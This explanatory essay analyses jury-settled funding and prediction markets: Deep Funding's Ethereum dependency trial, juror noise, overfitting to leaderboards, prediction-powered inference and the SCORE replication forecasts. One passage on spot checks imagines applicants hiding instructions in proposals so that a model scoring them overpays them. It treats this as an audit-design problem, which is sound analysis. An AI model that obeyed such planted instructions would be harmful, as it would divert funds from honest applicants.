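Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors cast 611 votes in the Deep Funding trial. Thirty of them compared Ethereum's direct dependencies, such as the programs that run the network and the tools for writing code on it. The other 21 compared child dependencies, the general software that those projects use. Sixty pairs of direct dependencies received exactly two votes, and the two jurors picked the same project in 63% of them, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Twenty-eight pairs of child dependencies received two votes, and the jurors agreed on 89% of them.

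Other accounts give different totals. Niemerg counts about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors and puts disagreement at 40%. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report on the funding round that followed the trial, gives 700. In the replies below it, an organiser links to 628 public rows and explains that Gasquez's 407 were those used for training and public scoring. The agreement rates of 63% and 89% come from the count of 611 votes, and both are based on few pairs. The rate for direct dependencies is based on 60 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 74%. The rate for child dependencies is based on 28 pairs, and the true rate could be between about 73% and 96%.

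The gap between the two groups is still informative. Child dependencies range from essential cryptography to minor scripts, while nearly all the direct dependencies are important, so the direct ones were harder for jurors to compare. Taking more time doesn't seem to have helped much. Judging by the time between votes, jurors typically spent 2.8 minutes on a pair of direct dependencies, and those who took longer mostly reached much the same answer.

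To see what 63% implies, suppose that each pair has a consensus favourite, and that each juror independently sides with it with probability q. Two jurors agree if both pick the favourite or both pick the other project, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.63, which gives q ≈ 0.755.

A single vote on direct dependencies therefore goes against the consensus about a quarter of the time. For child dependencies, the same calculation gives q ≈ 0.94. Both estimates assume that q is the same for every pair. But jurors would also agree 63% of the time if 26% of pairs had an obvious winner and the other 74% were pure toss-ups. Most pairs would then have no consensus for a model to predict, and the jury's answers to them would be a matter of chance.

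Jurors were even less reliable when judging how many times more one project was worth than another. Niemerg reports that their median multiple was 5, while the weights that best fit all the comparisons implied a median ratio of only 1.8. He concludes that jurors systematically overestimated differences, by a factor of roughly three. But disagreement alone would produce much of this gap. If one juror says that A is worth five times as much as B and another says the reverse, the median stated multiple is 5 and the best-fitting ratio is 1. If every juror says 5 and 75.5% of them favour the same project, the fitted ratio under squared error is 5 to the power 0.51, or about 2.3, and exaggeration may explain the rest of the gap.

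Gasquez found a clearer problem within individual jurors' answers, which were more consistent about the order of projects than about how many times more one was worth than another. No juror in his data ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. But some said that A was worth three times B and B twice C, which implies that A was worth six times C, and then said that A was worth only twice C. Some participants have proposed dropping the multiples for this reason. The organisers kept them because they feared that votes without multiples would spread money too evenly and reward teams for splitting one project into several.

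### Picking the best of many models

Noise in the votes makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose that model X picks the consensus favourite in 90% of pairs and model Y in 85%. X matches a juror's vote when both pick the favourite or both miss it, which happens 0.9 × 0.755 + 0.1 × 0.245 = 70.4% of the time. Y matches 67.9% of the time. The five-point gap shrinks to about 2.5 points, and even a model that always picked the favourite would match only 75.5% of the votes.

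A smaller gap takes more votes to detect. Suppose X and Y choose differently in 15% of pairs, with X right in 10% and Y right in 5%. If jurors never erred, about 160 votes would give X a 95% chance of finishing ahead. With jurors who side with the consensus 75.5% of the time, it takes about 620 votes, roughly as many as Deep Funding collected in its whole trial.

If three jurors judge each pair, the majority picks the consensus favourite about 85% of the time. The organiser then needs only about 330 pairs, but that means nearly 1,000 votes. Choosing between models takes fewer votes if they are spread over as many pairs as possible, and the thin coverage that Gasquez found does little harm there. Thin coverage does far more harm in settlement, where one juror's mistake can shift a project's share of the money. Repeated votes on the same pair are also the only way to learn how often jurors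 agree.

Luck becomes a bigger problem with more than two entrants. The Deep Funding trial drew 30 entries. If 30 equally good models each match 70% of votes in the long run and are tested on 200 votes, each score will typically differ from 70% by about three points. If the models also err independently, the luckiest will score about 77%, which is more than a perfect predictor of the consensus would average. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality, though less so when entries resemble one another. The effect grows slowly with the number of entries. The luckiest of 1,000 such models would score about 80%.

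As a safeguard, Gasquez suggests entering a naive baseline in the contest, such as weights that an expert could write down in ten minutes. If the winner cannot clearly beat that baseline on new votes, the contest has not added much.

These calculations assume that nobody adjusts a model to the votes that score it. A public leaderboard breaks this assumption by showing entrants their current scores. Suppose a leaderboard uses 100 votes, and an entrant who knows nothing about software submits 100 sets of random guesses. Each set matches about half the votes. The entrant keeps the sets that scored above 50, reverses every guess in the sets that scored below 50, and submits the majority answer for each pair. The adjusted sets each match about 54% of the public votes, and their majority matches about 79%, which ranks above a model that always predicts the consensus. The majority would still match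 only half the votes on any other pairs, because the entrant has only learned about the public votes from the scores.

Honest entrants can do the same thing unintentionally, since each change they keep because it raised the score fits the model more closely to those particular votes. One entrant in the second contest describes starting with nearly equal weights and submitting ever more unequal ones. Every step improved the score, until Solidity alone had about 37% of the money. That may reflect a view that most jurors share or a handful of extreme votes in the public sample, and entrants cannot tell which from the public score. In the first contest, according to Gasquez, fitting weights to the public training votes would have put an entrant in the top three on the leaderboard, though he says this approach "doesn't generalize at all". In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin,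 another entrant in that contest, calls overfitting the biggest risk when the data is this noisy and subjective.

The usual remedy is to decide the final ranking on votes that entrants never saw, and Deep Funding's organisers did hold some back. The public votes then no longer count towards the result. Gasquez would rather score entries on every comparison collected. Organisers can do this and still use only unseen votes if the jurors vote after entries close, as the teacher does. In his notes he proposes a variant in which the organisers publish an encoded list of the projects that jurors will evaluate, and decode it only once everyone has submitted. Participants can then check that nobody changed the list, but cannot concentrate their effort on the projects in it.

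### Correcting a model's average error

Instead of choosing among models, an organiser can use verdicts to measure how far one model is off and adjust for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this, building on a long-established technique from survey sampling. To estimate an average over many cases, of which people have judged only a few, they calculate

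average prediction on the unjudged cases − average of (prediction − verdict) on the judged cases.

Suppose the teacher wants to know the average mark she would give her students' essays. A model gives the 900 unread essays an average of 66. On the 100 essays she has read, the model's marks average 2 points higher than hers, so her estimate is 64. Angelopoulos and colleagues call these 2 points the rectifier.

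The gain is in precision. The 95% margin of error on the corrected average is

±1.96 × √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N),

where n is the number of judged cases, N the number of unjudged ones, σ₁ the standard deviation of the model's errors and σ₂ that of its predictions. If the marks vary with a standard deviation of 12 and the model's errors with one of 4.5, the margin is about ±1.2 points. Using only her own 100 marks, the teacher would have a margin of ±2.4, and she would have to read about 400 essays to halve it. The method needs no assumption about how the model works. A biased model causes no harm, because the second term removes the bias, and an erratic one only widens the margin.

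Using the model's marks can also make the margin much wider. If they had nothing to do with the teacher's, the margin would be ±3.4, worse than ignoring the model altogether. A later refinement multiplies the model's marks by a weight λ in both terms of the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as using human judgments alone. For the good model above, the best λ is about 0.84, which reduces the margin to ±1.1. For the useless model, the best λ is zero, which leaves only the teacher's marks.

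Correcting a model's answers with jury verdicts tends to help less on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model would approve 30% of 1,000 grants. Jurors check 100 of them, refuse 8 that the model approved and approve 3 that it refused. The model over-approves by a net 5 points, so the corrected approval rate is 25%. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a margin of about ±7 points, compared with ±8.5 from the 100 verdicts alone. The model saves the jurors only modest effort because it disagrees with them on 11 of the 100 cases.

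Ordinary margins are also valid only if the organiser fixes the sample in advance. An organiser who watches the results and stops as soon as the margin looks small enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives margins that remain valid under such early stopping, even when the model's judgments guide which cases people check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings built from pairwise comparisons, where earlier votes influence which pair people see next. Both methods would suit a jury that concentrates on disputed projects, as Deep Funding's designers want theirs to do.

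A funding jury's verdicts can correct a model only if the model does not depend on them. An organiser therefore cannot safely use the same 100 verdicts to pick the winner of a contest and then to correct it. The winner came first partly because its errors happened to be small on those cases, and they will usually be larger elsewhere. The teacher could use 50 essays to choose a model and the other 50 to correct it, but her margin would grow from ±1.2 to about ±1.5. The correction also moves the model towards the jury's average, including any juror bias.

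Subtracting a model's average error from its scores has no effect when the scores are shares of a fixed sum. The model's weights and the jury's both add up to 100%, so the model's average error over all projects is always zero. The correction works for originality scores, which have no fixed total. If jurors scored 50 projects and found that a model overstated originality by 0.08 on average, the organisers could lower all its scores by that amount. They would still not know which projects the model had scored too high and which too low.

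### Rescaling the winner

A jury can correct how unequal a set of shares is. Gasquez's notes propose that the organisers first pick the model that agrees best with the jurors on a small set of well-tested pairs, then use the same pairs to fit a single number, a, that stretches or compresses that model's weights. Using the same votes twice is less risky here than in a correction with many parameters, because a single number leaves little room to fit chance patterns.

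Suppose the winning model gives three projects weights in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, or shares of 76%, 19% and 5%. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choice, predicts that a project with four times the weight of another will win 80% of votes against it. If jurors prefer it only two thirds of the time, the organisers raise each weight to the power a = ½. The ratio becomes 4 to 2 to 1, the predicted share of votes falls to two thirds, and the shares become 57%, 29% and 14%. The order stays the same, so this adjustment cannot correct a wrong ranking.

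Jurors may favour a project two thirds of the time because it is worth only a little more than its rival, or because it is worth much more and a third of them voted carelessly. The fit cannot distinguish these cases, so carelessness makes the funding more equal. If jurors voted at random, *a* would be close to zero and every project would get about the same amount. Fitting *a* to the jurors' stated multiples would not avoid this, because careless votes for the weaker project also shrink a fitted ratio. It would also bring back the multiples that did not add up.

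### What fifty checks can miss

A random sample measures common errors well but rare ones badly. Suppose jurors check n randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If a share p of all answers were wrong, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The jurors can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/n. If they check 50 of 1,000 answers and find no errors, nearly 60 of the 1,000 could still be wrong. If they check 0.01% of a million answers, that is 100 answers, and even if all 100 are correct, up to about 30,000 of the million could be wrong.

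Whether that matters depends on how large the errors are. Suppose five applicants out of 1,000 hide instructions in their proposals, and each gets 40 times what a normal applicant gets. Together they take about 17% of the money. If the jury draws 50 applications at random, there is a 77% chance that it sees none of the five. In that case, the correction described above would miss them too, and its margin of error would be misleadingly small, because the organisers estimate the spread of the model's errors from the same 50 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the simple margin for large samples, and 50 cases is too few when nearly all the damage comes from one answer in 200.

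Drawing cases in proportion to the money at stake would make inflated grants easier to find. In the example, each draw would have a 17% chance of landing on one of the five inflated grants, so 50 draws would almost certainly find at least one. The organisers could still keep payments and averages fair by dividing each result by its known probability of being drawn. This works only for overpayment, because a valuable project to which the model gives almost nothing would almost never be drawn. The organisers therefore also have to draw some cases without regard to the amounts.

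The rule of 3/n also assumes that a checker recognises an error on sight, but jurors are noisy. On pairs of direct dependencies, they would vote against even a flawless model about 12 times in 50, so a real mistake is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. A grant at 40 times its proper size would still stand out. A moderate error would show up only if several jurors judged the same case, which would leave fewer votes for cases that nobody has checked.

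## Markets on scientific studies of which only some are replicated

Scientists have run replication markets, which are similar to the jury design but are settled by a repeated experiment instead of a juror's opinion. People trade $1 contracts on whether a published finding will hold up in a replication, which repeats the study on new participants or new data with methods as close as possible to the original. Most of these markets count a finding as replicated if the repeat shows a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By the usual convention, an effect is significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, is below 5%.

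### When researchers repeat every study

The economist Anna Dreber and co-authors ran the first large test of these markets in 2012 and 2014, alongside a project that repeated studies from three psychology journals, and published it in 2015. Camerer and co-authors covered 18 findings from experimental economics in 2016 and 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature* in 2018. Another group covered 24 psychology findings from Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated the same studies. Participants, mostly academics, first gave their own forecasts in a survey and then traded for ten days to two weeks with tokens that the organisers later exchanged for money. Researchers planned to repeat every listed study, so traders had a reason to assess all of them.

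Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the four data sets. They counted a market as right if it closed at 50 cents or more and the finding replicated, or if it closed below 50 cents and the finding did not.

| Source of the findings | Findings | Held up | Average price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals (Dreber) | 40 | 38% | 56 cents | 70% | 58% |
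| Experimental economics (Camerer, 2016) | 18 | 61% | 75 cents | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64 cents | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* (Camerer, 2018) | 21 | 62% | 63 cents | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63 cents | 73% | 66% |

Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, only slightly higher than the 0.56 for the average survey answers the same people had given before trading. Traders were also too optimistic, pricing the average finding at 63 cents when about half replicated.

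These hit rates look less impressive next to fixed bets. Betting against every psychology finding would have been right 62% of the time, compared with the market's 70%, and betting on every economics finding would have matched the market's 61%. *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a critique on the Replicability-Index blog, found that the psychology markets did not do significantly better than always betting on failure, and that the second batch of markets did much worse than the first. Over all 103 findings, though, always betting on success or always betting on failure would have been right only about half the time, so the traders did have some useful information.

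Some of what the forecasters knew was easy to find. Gordon and colleagues report that the original study's p-value predicted the outcome of the replication, and anyone can read that number without studying the experiment. Forecasters do worse when they have no earlier result to go on. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* studied markets on 22 results from new studies rather than replications, and found little evidence that researchers could predict them.

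### Three thousand claims and a few dozen checks

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, started a much larger programme called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). According to The New York Times (2026), it began when a DARPA manager asked whether artificial intelligence could predict how far to trust a study. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the plan. Researchers collected 30,000 social science papers from 2009 to 2018, drew 3,000 at random and extracted a claim from each. Human forecasters would estimate every claim's chance of replicating, other teams would replicate a small share to test the forecasters, and machine-learning teams would then try to automate the forecasting. The design resembles distilled human judgement, but adds a check on the people the machines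 learn from.

Two teams collected the human forecasts. repliCATS, at the University of Melbourne, had groups of participants make estimates, discuss them and revise them. Replication Markets ran ten monthly rounds of about 300 claims each, with a week of private surveys followed by two weeks of trading. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) report in *Replication Markets* that more than 1,500 people were eligible to take part but only about 150 were active, about half the number of claims in a round.

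The team expected about 100 replications with new participants and about 150 on existing data, drawn as a stratified random sample (a random draw within each of several groups). *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) put the share of claims selected at about 5%. According to Liu and colleagues, the sample is drawn after trading, so traders had no list of the chosen claims. Traders might still guess which claims would count, so Liu and colleagues designed the market to divide payoffs by the chance of selection.

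That correction requires knowing the chance that each study will be rerun, and in practice this depended largely on feasibility. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Of 3,900 papers in the enlarged programme, the researchers drew 1,500 at random as eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 of these and finished 164, choosing partly by cost and by who was available. Psychology made up 24% of the papers but 35% of the finished replications, while political science made up 14% of the papers and 9% of the finished replications. A trader could reasonably have guessed that teams were more likely to rerun a short questionnaire than a study of schools over many years, but nobody could have calculated the true chance for either in advance.

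Liu and colleagues hoped that later programmes would use forecasts to choose which claims to replicate. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports such an attempt. Forecasters assessed 41 experiments, researchers repeated 26 of them, and the survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes.

### Prizes before the results

Replications take a year or more, so Liu and colleagues paid survey participants by a method that needs no replication. A surrogate scoring rule constructs a stand-in answer for each claim from the other participants' forecasts, and then corrects for the stand-in's errors. Let e₁ be the chance that the stand-in is "failure" when the claim would in fact replicate, and e₀ the chance that it is "success" when the claim would fail. Let S(y, 1) and S(y, 0) be the ordinary scores of a forecast y after a success and after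 a failure. When the stand-in is "success", the forecaster earns

[(1 − e₀) × S(y, 1) − e₁ × S(y, 0)] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁).

When it is "failure", the two outcomes and the two error rates swap places.

Under the quadratic score, a forecast of 70% earns 0.91 if the claim replicates and 0.51 if it fails. If both error rates are 20%, the formula pays 1.04 when the stand-in is "success" and 0.38 when it is "failure". For a claim that would really replicate, the stand-in is "success" 80% of the time, so the average payment is 0.8 × 1.04 + 0.2 × 0.38, or 0.91. For a claim that would really fail, the average is 0.51. In both cases, the average equals what the forecast would have earned from a real replication.

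The guarantee depends on the error rates, which Liu and colleagues estimated from the participants' own forecasts across many questions, so a mistake that most participants share will not show up as an error. As a check, the team compared the survey results with market prices and found a strong correlation, but many of the same people had produced both. In the opening round, 64% of traders had also filled in the survey.

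The two kinds of prize in that opening round differed in timing. The survey could be scored without replications, and it had a pool of $960, in prizes from $20 to $80 for the top 24 participants. The market had a pool of $4,320, which the organisers would divide according to points earned once the replications were complete. Liu and colleagues found that monthly prizes raised participation. The Melbourne team rewarded volume instead of accuracy, and in its last round repliCATS (2020) offered $500 to the participant who assessed the most claims.

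Forecasting ended in September 2020, but the pandemic led the teams to postpone their replications to 2022. Gordon's 2021 thesis therefore contains a detailed plan for analysing the results but no results.

### How the forecasts turned out

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, scored both teams against 37 high-powered replications. Replication Markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and repliCATS 68%, a gap of about two claims. The teams tied on a measure that doesn't use the 50% cut-off. Given a random pair of claims, one that replicated and one that failed, each team's forecast was higher for the one that replicated about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

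The hit rate matches that of the earlier markets, in which every study was due to be repeated, so the prospect of so few checks did not visibly make the forecasts much worse. But the 73% hit rate is based on only 37 claims, about one in 80 of those forecast. Its margin of error is roughly 14 points, so a large loss of accuracy could go unnoticed.

In August 2019, the team asked 226 people in the opening round what share of claims would replicate overall and in each field. Their forecasts can now also be compared with Tyner and colleagues' results.

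| Field | Average forecast, 2019 | Papers that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 42.5% of 24 |
| Political science | 49% | 52.0% of 15 |
| Sociology and criminology | 45% | 51.1% of 18 |
| Business | 43% | 47.2% of 36 |
| Psychology | 42% | 49.0% of 58 |
| Education | 42% | 63.1% of 13 |
| All fields | 49% | 49.3% of 164 |

The forecasters predicted the overall replication rate almost exactly. They ranked economics first and education joint last, but the order was reversed in the replications. Tyner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between fields, so chance may explain much of the reversal, but the data don't support the forecasters' confidence in economics. The forecasters also expected newer papers to replicate more often, with predicted rates rising from 43% for 2009–2010 to 55% for 2017–2018, but the replications showed no significant trend.

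An extra round on 100 claims from COVID-19 preprints tested what trading contributes. The team set each opening price from the original p-value. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that the opening prices were right for 76% of the claims that researchers later tried to replicate, and the final prices for 69%. The sample was small and the margins of error on the average errors overlap widely, so trading may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped. In jury markets, a model's starting weights serve as the opening prices, and traders have to improve on them to be worth paying.

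### Machines against people

SCORE's machine teams did worse than its human forecasters. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems, one of which used synthetic prediction markets, which have no human traders. The teams designed the systems to predict what the human experts would say about each claim. They reproduced the general spread of human forecasts with modest success, but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

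The Center for Open Science (COS), a nonprofit that helped run SCORE, then opened the problem to outside teams in a competition that began in 2025. The competition used the Brier score, which is the penalty part of the quadratic score. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% on every claim scores 0.25.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top fifth of forecasts | Replicated, bottom fifth |
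|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | about 4 points more than bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

Before the second round, COS released the first round's outcomes, and the teams trained on them. The first two rounds drew on SCORE, where 52% and then 55% of claims replicated. The third used a separate project on health behaviour, where 46% did. COS suspects that teams had anchored on the earlier rates. The arithmetic supports this, because forecasting 54% on every claim, which takes no knowledge of the claims, would have beaten the benchmark in round two with a score of 0.247 but missed it in round three with 0.255.

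A score just under 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of skill. The gap between the top and bottom fifths is better evidence, and it persisted on new material. But COS used each team's best-performing set of predictions, which it identified after seeing the outcomes, so luck somewhat inflates every team's results. COS wants automated forecasts to score consistently below 0.20 before they are used to evaluate research. Automated forecasts have clearly improved, but no published analysis has yet compared these newer systems with SCORE's human forecasters on the same claims, so we don't know whether they have caught up.

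People and programs can also trade in the same market. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, describes an experiment with 30 test claims. When only programs traded, final prices were between about 0.62 and 0.76 on every claim, so the programs predicted that all 30 would replicate. Mixed markets had the smallest average error in sociology (0.42) and political science (0.39), and people alone did best in psychology (0.38). Forecasting 50% on every claim would have given an average error of 0.5.

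### Replications and juries as sources of truth

A replication can also give the wrong answer. Tyner and colleagues designed large replications, with a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But the median effect in the replications was only 40% as large as in the originals, and a study with that much power would miss a real effect of 40% of the original size more than half the time. Since the market price forecasts the replication's result, traders who rightly believe that an effect exists but that the paper exaggerated it should often bet on failure.

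Whether a finding counts as replicated also depends on the criterion used. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, partly because some criteria suited only some of the papers. Someone who bet against every finding would have won 71% of the bets under the strictest criterion and 25% under the most lenient. One criterion was the researchers' own judgment of whether the finding had held up, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the significance test. These researchers in effect applied the standard rule, though Tyner and colleagues concede that other raters might not.

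Replicators also have to decide what counts as the same study. Tyner and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment on political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Devezer and Buzbas (2026), in *The Difference Between “Replicable” and “Not replicable” is not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, argue that inexact repeats do not all sample the same underlying process, and that counting their yes-or-no verdicts hides this. Almenberg and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, suggested betting on the result of a named experiment, under a rule for judging it that everybody accepts beforehand, because no single error-prone test can prove a hypothesis. A jury market can likewise fix its voting formula before trading starts.

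Even so, the participants in a replication, unlike jurors, have no opinion about the market, and their behaviour does not become more favourable to a finding because academics admire it. This is how the organisers of the early markets learned that their traders were overoptimistic by 14 percentage points. If a panel of similar academics had settled those markets, the panel would probably have been optimistic too, and the prices would have looked accurate. Similarly, SCORE's machines would have earned some credit in a contest that scored them only on their fit to human forecasts, but they earned none when scored against the replications. In a jury market, therefore, a 73% hit rate would show how well traders know the jurors. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) studied such a case in science, the Research Excellence Framework,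 in which panels of experts grade the research of British universities.

Juries can cover more questions than replications can. A juror can judge any drawn question in minutes, while SCORE's replicators finished about one in nine of the eligible papers, several years late. Asking more jurors the same question is also cheap, whereas a second replication means paying for the whole experiment again. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, nonetheless conclude that replicating is far more informative than forecasting. Their markets forecast that about 70% of 28 classic psychology findings would replicate, and 57% did.

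## Deep Funding: dividing money among Ethereum's open-source projects

Deep Funding asks jurors what share of a fund each piece of software deserves, because no experiment can settle that question the way a replication can settle a bet on a published finding. Since late 2024 its organisers, who include Ethereum Foundation staff, have tried this with real money, first as a contest among models and then as a set of markets meant to divide $350,000.

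### Credit for software that uses other software

Programmers build most software out of other people's software. The developers of go-ethereum, for example, rely on cryptography libraries that other teams maintain, and those teams rely on further libraries. A donor who wants to support all of these teams has to decide how much each one deserves. In *Deep Funding: A Visual Guide in 3 Easy Steps*, Kevin Owocki (2026), a co-founder of the grants organisation Gitcoin, estimates that Ethereum's software has roughly 40,000 dependencies. He adds that using many evaluators encourages projects to campaign for votes, while using only a few encourages private lobbying.

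Existing methods can also spread money too evenly. Yeung and colleagues cite a round on Octant, another funding platform, in which a dashboard of Ethereum statistics received as much as Protocol Guild, which they describe as a collection of the programs that run the network. They think equal funding may be reasonable for small one-off grants, but not for millions of dollars a year.

Deep Funding splits the problem into many small questions, each about how much of the credit for one project belongs to another. The answers are weights on a graph with Ethereum at the top. Each project directly below Ethereum has a weight equal to its share of the credit for Ethereum, and these weights add up to 1. Each project also has an originality score, which is the share of its credit that it keeps. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the Brave browser might get 0.2, because its developers started from the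 code of another browser, and Solidity 0.8, because its developers try to use few dependencies. Each project's dependencies also have weights that add up to 1, which determine how they divide the credit the project passes on.

The organisers follow the money through one example in their status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Suppose that go-ethereum has a weight of 0.1 in a fund of $350,000, which entitles it to $35,000. With an originality score of 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. Each dependency then receives

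fund × project's weight × (1 − originality score) × dependency's weight.

A cryptography library with a weight of 0.2 among go-ethereum's dependencies would receive $1,400. If the library also has a weight of 0.1 among the dependencies of a second project, and that project has a weight of 0.05 and an originality score of 0.5, the library would receive another $875.

Because the formula multiplies three estimates, a small error in the estimates for a top-level project can greatly change how much money its dependencies receive. If the jury scored go-ethereum's originality at 70% instead of 80%, go-ethereum would lose an eighth of its money, but its dependencies would receive 50% more.

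The sums at the bottom of the graph are small. When the organisers wrote the status report in early 2026, the market gave its highest weight, 3.3%, to Foundry, a toolkit for writing and testing Ethereum programs, and 3.1% to go-ethereum. At that weight, go-ethereum would receive $10,850 and, with an originality score of 80%, pass on $2,170. The round covers 98 projects with 3,677 links to dependencies, or about 38 per project. An average project with the same originality score would pass on about $714, or $19 per dependency. The organisers expect to send money to about 3,000 software repositories and want to track how many ever claim it.

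### The first contest and the trial run

The organisers announced $250,000 for the first contest. By Owocki's account, $170,000 was for projects, divided according to the weights of the winning models, $40,000 was for the models that best matched the jury's spot checks, and $40,000 was for interesting open-source models. According to the project's page on Karma, a site where grant recipients report on their work, the project began with a prediction challenge on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. A later stage, with a deadline of 30 June 2025, offered $30,000 to entrants and $20,000 to people who improved the contest's design, according to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. Entrants had to explain their methods to qualify for a prize, but they could do so after the deadline so that nobody could copy them.

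The organisers then ran a contest and a market side by side on the same 45 code repositories. These belonged to Protocol Guild, to the Argot Collective, which maintains Solidity, and to a guild of people who build developer tools. The organisers scored both using the jurors' comparisons, of which they counted about 700.

The contest drew 30 entries. Drips, a program that splits payments automatically, used the winning entry's weights to divide the money among the 45 repositories. In the market, traders staked more than $10,000 on how the jurors would judge the same repositories. The organisers gave ten model builders a subsidy to trade with. Five made a profit, three had minor losses, and the status report gives no result for the other two. The organisers took this as good news for a system in which people gain or lose money according to how accurately they judge.

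Their figures on liquidity, the money they put into the market maker, are more informative. They supplied about $44,000 and got back about $38,000. They call the $6,000 difference the cost of obtaining information, assuming that the market ended closer to the jurors' scores than it began. The loss supports that assumption, because market makers lose money to better-informed traders. If trading explains the loss, trades must on balance have moved prices towards the jury's weights.

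The same figures make the five profits less impressive. Traders gained what the market maker lost, so as a group they may have earned nearly 60 cents for every dollar they staked. With returns that high, half of the subsidised builders could finish ahead without much skill. Some of the answers may also have been public, because contest entrants could see 407 of the jurors' comparisons and the organisers settled the market on the full set, which included them. A trader with that file could look up much of what others had to predict.

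### From a contest to three markets

Yeung and colleagues wanted the market to replace the contest as the way to divide money. A market would remove the reward for entering many times, and they expected it to let people specialise too. A contestant has to submit a weight for every repository, including those they know nothing about, while a trader who understands only cryptography libraries can bet on just those. The team also expected a market to need less manual work, so it could run repeatedly and keep the weights up to date.

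The source of the payments also changes, from outside prize money in a contest to the sponsor's liquidity and other traders' losses in a market.

The markets run on Seer, a prediction-market platform whose team helped operate the round. There are three types of market, one for each kind of weight in the graph.

The market for project weights resembles a market on how many seats each party will win in a parliament. As with the originality tokens, a full set costs $1, but here each token pays the weight that the jurors' comparisons imply for its project. A go-ethereum token bought at 3.1 cents pays 5 cents if the jury's weight is 5%. Nothing needs to be cancelled, because the comparisons can yield a weight for every project they link to the others.

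Each project has its own market for its originality score, using the UP and DOWN tokens that pay only if the jury judges that project. The markets for dependencies combine the two designs. If the jury judges the dependencies of ten projects, a full set of tokens for any one of those projects pays 10 cents, and the token for a library with a weight of 20% pays two cents. Tokens for the dependencies of the other 88 projects pay nothing.

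Yeung and colleagues, who call the market a "denoisifier", hope its price will be more accurate than the jury's own estimate. They model the jury's estimate of a project's weight as the true weight plus juror bias plus chance error. Traders cannot predict chance error, so the price should leave it out. A trader who knows the jurors' bias will include it in the price, but one who doesn't know which way the jurors lean will trade until the price equals the true weight. Yeung and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the jurors' identities secret until trading ends, or choosing the jurors late.

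The argument assumes that traders know neither who the jurors are nor what they favour. But by early 2026 the organisers had published 628 comparisons from the trial run, from which anyone could see which kinds of project jurors favoured. If the next jurors had similar tastes, a well-informed trader would do best to trade toward prices that reflected that bias.

### How 98 repositories got into the round

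The first round to divide money using market prices was part of Gitcoin Grants 24 (GG24), which Gitcoin opened in October 2025. Gitcoin had mostly used quadratic funding, in which many small donors determine how a larger pool is shared, and a project with many donors receives more than a project that raised the same total from a few. Gitcoin's *GG24 Domains and Allocations* gives a budget of $600,000 for developer tools and infrastructure, with $425,000 from Gitcoin and $175,000 from partners. Quadratic funding was to distribute $200,000 of this and Deep Funding $350,000.

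The organisers wanted to leave most of the selection of repositories to a model. They carried over 44 repositories from the trial run without further checks. They then collected 201 more from an open call and experts' suggestions, and had the winning model from the trial run pick the top 80. They removed 27 of those by hand because the developers had made no changes in the previous three months or described the projects as applications rather than infrastructure, which left 53. Finally, they added Deep Funding's own repository so that the mechanism could help fund itself, bringing the total to 98.

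The model's decisions about which projects to include affected more money than any later adjustment to a weight, because a project it left out could receive no project weight. No juror checked these decisions. The model had won by predicting verdicts on 45 well-known repositories, but many of the 201 candidates were smaller or more specialised, so its record was weak evidence of how well it would rank them. A spot check of 20 of the 121 rejected repositories would have taken little effort and shown whether jurors ranked any of them above projects that got in.

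Judging repositories one at a time also penalised teams that split their code across several. The organisers mention that the developers of the statistics dashboard from the Octant example keep their code in three repositories, none of which was good enough to qualify alone.

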